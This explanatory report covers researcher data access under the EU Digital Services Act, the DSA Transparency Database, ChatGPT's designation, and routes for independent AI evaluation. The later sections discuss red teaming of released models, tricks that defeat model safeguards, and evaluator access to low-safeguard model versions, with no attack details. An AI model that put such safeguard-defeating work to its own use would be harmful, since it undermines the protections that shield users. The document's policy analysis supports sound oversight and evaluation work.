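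A service counts as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com among the companies that run such services. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Researchers may use Article 40 only to study these risks or the companies' efforts to reduce them.

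### How researchers get internal data

For public data, such as posts that anyone can see, researchers apply to the company itself. For internal data, they need a regulator's approval:

1. The researchers apply through an EU website, with a separate application for each platform.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days (about four months), or explains why it needs longer.
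3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the deadline and the security measures.
4. The platform provides the data or asks the regulator to change the request.
5. The researchers publish their results free of charge.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, sets out seven conditions for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to secure the data. They must also show that they need the data and that their project concerns systemic risk, and promise to publish the results. They can work anywhere in the world. The EU's definition of a research organisation covers universities and other non-profit bodies whose main purpose is research, so most journalists don't qualify.

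The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Researchers can ask, for example, for records of what individual users saw or for the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows people different versions of a feature and compares how they behave. They could use the test results to find out whether a company knew, before launching a new feed, that the feed would show teenagers more harmful posts.

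Outsiders can't easily tell what internal data platforms hold, so platforms must publish catalogues of their data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called these catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers may also request data that the catalogues leave out.

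A platform can object only if it does not have the data or if providing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. Commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator can instead change how researchers see the data, for example by requiring them to work in a secure computing environment that records what they do and prevents them from taking the data out.

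In the *Washington Post*'s lawsuit over Tesla's crash reports, the court could only order the regulator to release the software versions to everyone or let the regulator withhold them. Under a rule like Article 40, a safety researcher could use the software versions to study whether an update had prevented crashes, but Tesla's competitors could not see them.

A platform can delay an application for months by contesting it. It has 15 days to object, and the regulator has another 15 to respond. The platform can then ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator may decline the request. Mediation can add up to 65 working days. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a fully contested application could take about eight months, and the platform can go to court at any point.

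### The first applications

Researchers have been able to apply since late October 2025. Earlier that year, 116 researchers answered a survey by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that those who planned to apply expected to submit 448 applications in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, regulators had received only 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), about a ninth of what this group alone had forecast. The survey was informal, and some researchers may be waiting to see how others fare, but so large a gap suggests that the procedure has put many people off.

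In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any application for internal data. Less than two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries of search results draw readers away from news sites. These accounts conflict, and Weller's is probably more reliable because GESIS advises applicants. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data. Even if Vermeulen and Lemoine are right, very few researchers had obtained internal data after more than ten months.

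In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own application failed. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's own research tool, and for internal material such as posts that users had reported. They applied the day the website opened and learned on 19 February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven conditions.

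One failure was a formality: the team's proof of employment was not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. More seriously, the regulator found that the team had not sufficiently justified its request for the data or shown that it could keep them secure.

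Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application like a research grant proposal, which other academics would judge. But it was a legal procedure, and a company could challenge the outcome in court. They also applied before regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants may do better.

### Who can afford to apply

Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A large university employs such people, but a small charity may not. In the Irish survey, 82% of respondents worked at universities or other academic institutions and 12% at non-governmental organisations. Only 39% had access to a secure computing environment, and 16% had full funding for their planned applications. Funding was the most common obstacle, named by 58%, and 43% worried about legal,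 personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms.

These figures don't show whether well-funded universities dominate. The regulator found its respondents through research networks and did not ask how rich their employers were. The Commission's account of the 49 applications does not identify the applicants' institutions. The rules clearly favour organisations with lawyers and security staff, but the Dutch team failed even though two universities backed it and two of its members had taken part in a pilot scheme for Article 40.

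Shared services would reduce the disadvantage for smaller organisations. GESIS has begun advising applicants, and a national research centre could also let charities use its secure computers.

### Public data and the fine on X

Researchers who want public data don't need a regulator's approval, and charities can apply as well as universities. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that applicants must still be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. But the company that holds the data decides whether they qualify. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had used a platform's access programme, two received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none.

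Approval rates vary widely between companies. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin collects researchers' reports of how their applications went. X had refused about three quarters of the reported applications to it, while TikTok had approved about three quarters, according to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026). Disappointed applicants may be more likely to report, but that would affect both companies' figures, so it does not readily explain the difference. Researchers also described incomplete data and refusals on grounds the law does not allow.

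The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. It has also accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. The Commission has no comparable record of enforcing access to internal data, because no regulator has sent a platform a request for it.

### The open database of moderation decisions

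The Digital Services Act also created the DSA Transparency Database, which researchers and anyone else can search or download without permission. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. Since September 2023 the largest platforms have also had to send a copy, without personal data, to the database, which the Commission runs.

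Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

Goanta and Iamnitchi also worked on *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024), which examined 131 million statements in the database from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but concluded that the database's structure gave platforms too much discretion over how they reported their decisions. Goanta and Iamnitchi could not obtain TikTok's internal data, but they had been able to study these records without applying for access.

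The main limitation is that the database does not contain the posts. If a platform reports that it removed a million posts for hate speech, readers cannot tell how many really were hate speech or how many similar posts it left online.

Vetted access could fill this gap, because the Commission's rules let researchers request archives of moderated content. A team could pick 1,000 statements at random and ask for the posts behind them. If 150 of the removals were mistakes, the platform's error rate would be about 15%, give or take two percentage points. The team would need only a tiny fraction of the posts, which would make the request easier to justify.

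### What researchers could learn about ChatGPT

Article 40 will soon cover ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027.

Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to investigate how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. System cards can report how a model performs on test questions, but OpenAI's internal records could show what real users were told about an election and which news sites the answers cited. It is less certain whether researchers could study conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled the question.

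### Protection and access for independent AI evaluators

A researcher needs to test a model, rather than read a company's records, to find out whether it would help someone plan a cyberattack. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, may break the developer's terms of service if it involves trying to get dangerous answers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action.

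They asked developers for a "safe harbour". Developers would promise not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found, and to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. These promises would help researchers check and publish findings that a developer might not welcome, though they wouldn't give researchers internal information.

In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard form for researchers to report flaws, disclosure programmes at every developer, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on others, so sharing one report could lead several companies to fix the same fault.

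The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides deeper access. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, with exceptions for models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed. The access covers versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Developers also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But signing is voluntary, and developers set the criteria for choosing evaluators.

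| Route | Who selects the researchers | What they could do that a published report does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Article 40, internal data | A national regulator | Study what real users saw and what the company's own experiments found |
| Safe harbour | Nobody, if they follow the rules | Attack a released model and publish the results with less fear of reprisal |
| Shared flaw reports | Nobody | Warn every affected developer at once |
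| EU code of practice | The developer | Test what a model can do with few safeguards, and read its reasoning |

### Risks of access and the power to choose

The privacy objection has a well-known precedent in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data that an academic's app had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users. Because universities anywhere can use Article 40, Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that personal data may end up in countries with weaker protection. Platforms argued that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, although Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. That makes the platforms' argument less convincing, but data can still leak from a university, and secure computing environments are a better answer to that risk than refusing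 access.

The main danger with AI models is misuse. A criminal could pose as a researcher to get access, and would especially value a version with few safeguards. That risk justifies strict vetting for access to such a version, and perhaps allowing tests only on the developer's premises. It is a weaker reason to deny protection to people who test a released model, since criminals can already open an account. Trade secrets are also less of a problem than with published documents, because an evaluator can test what a model does without learning how the developer built it.

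Careful vetting takes a lot of staff time. In September 2025 the Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. By May 2026 it had had at most 49 applications to handle. If the survey's forecasts had been right, it would have received 317 in six months.

Whoever vets researchers also influences which questions they can ask. A cautious regulator may reject a useful project over its paperwork. A developer has a stronger motive to interfere, and it can choose sympathetic evaluators. It can also keep evaluators away from awkward subjects, as OpenAI did with METR after the Hugging Face hack.

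In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers' accounts to protect. The company under examination would no longer make that decision, and a researcher who wanted to try a few hundred prompts on a released model would not have to wait four months for a regulator's answer.
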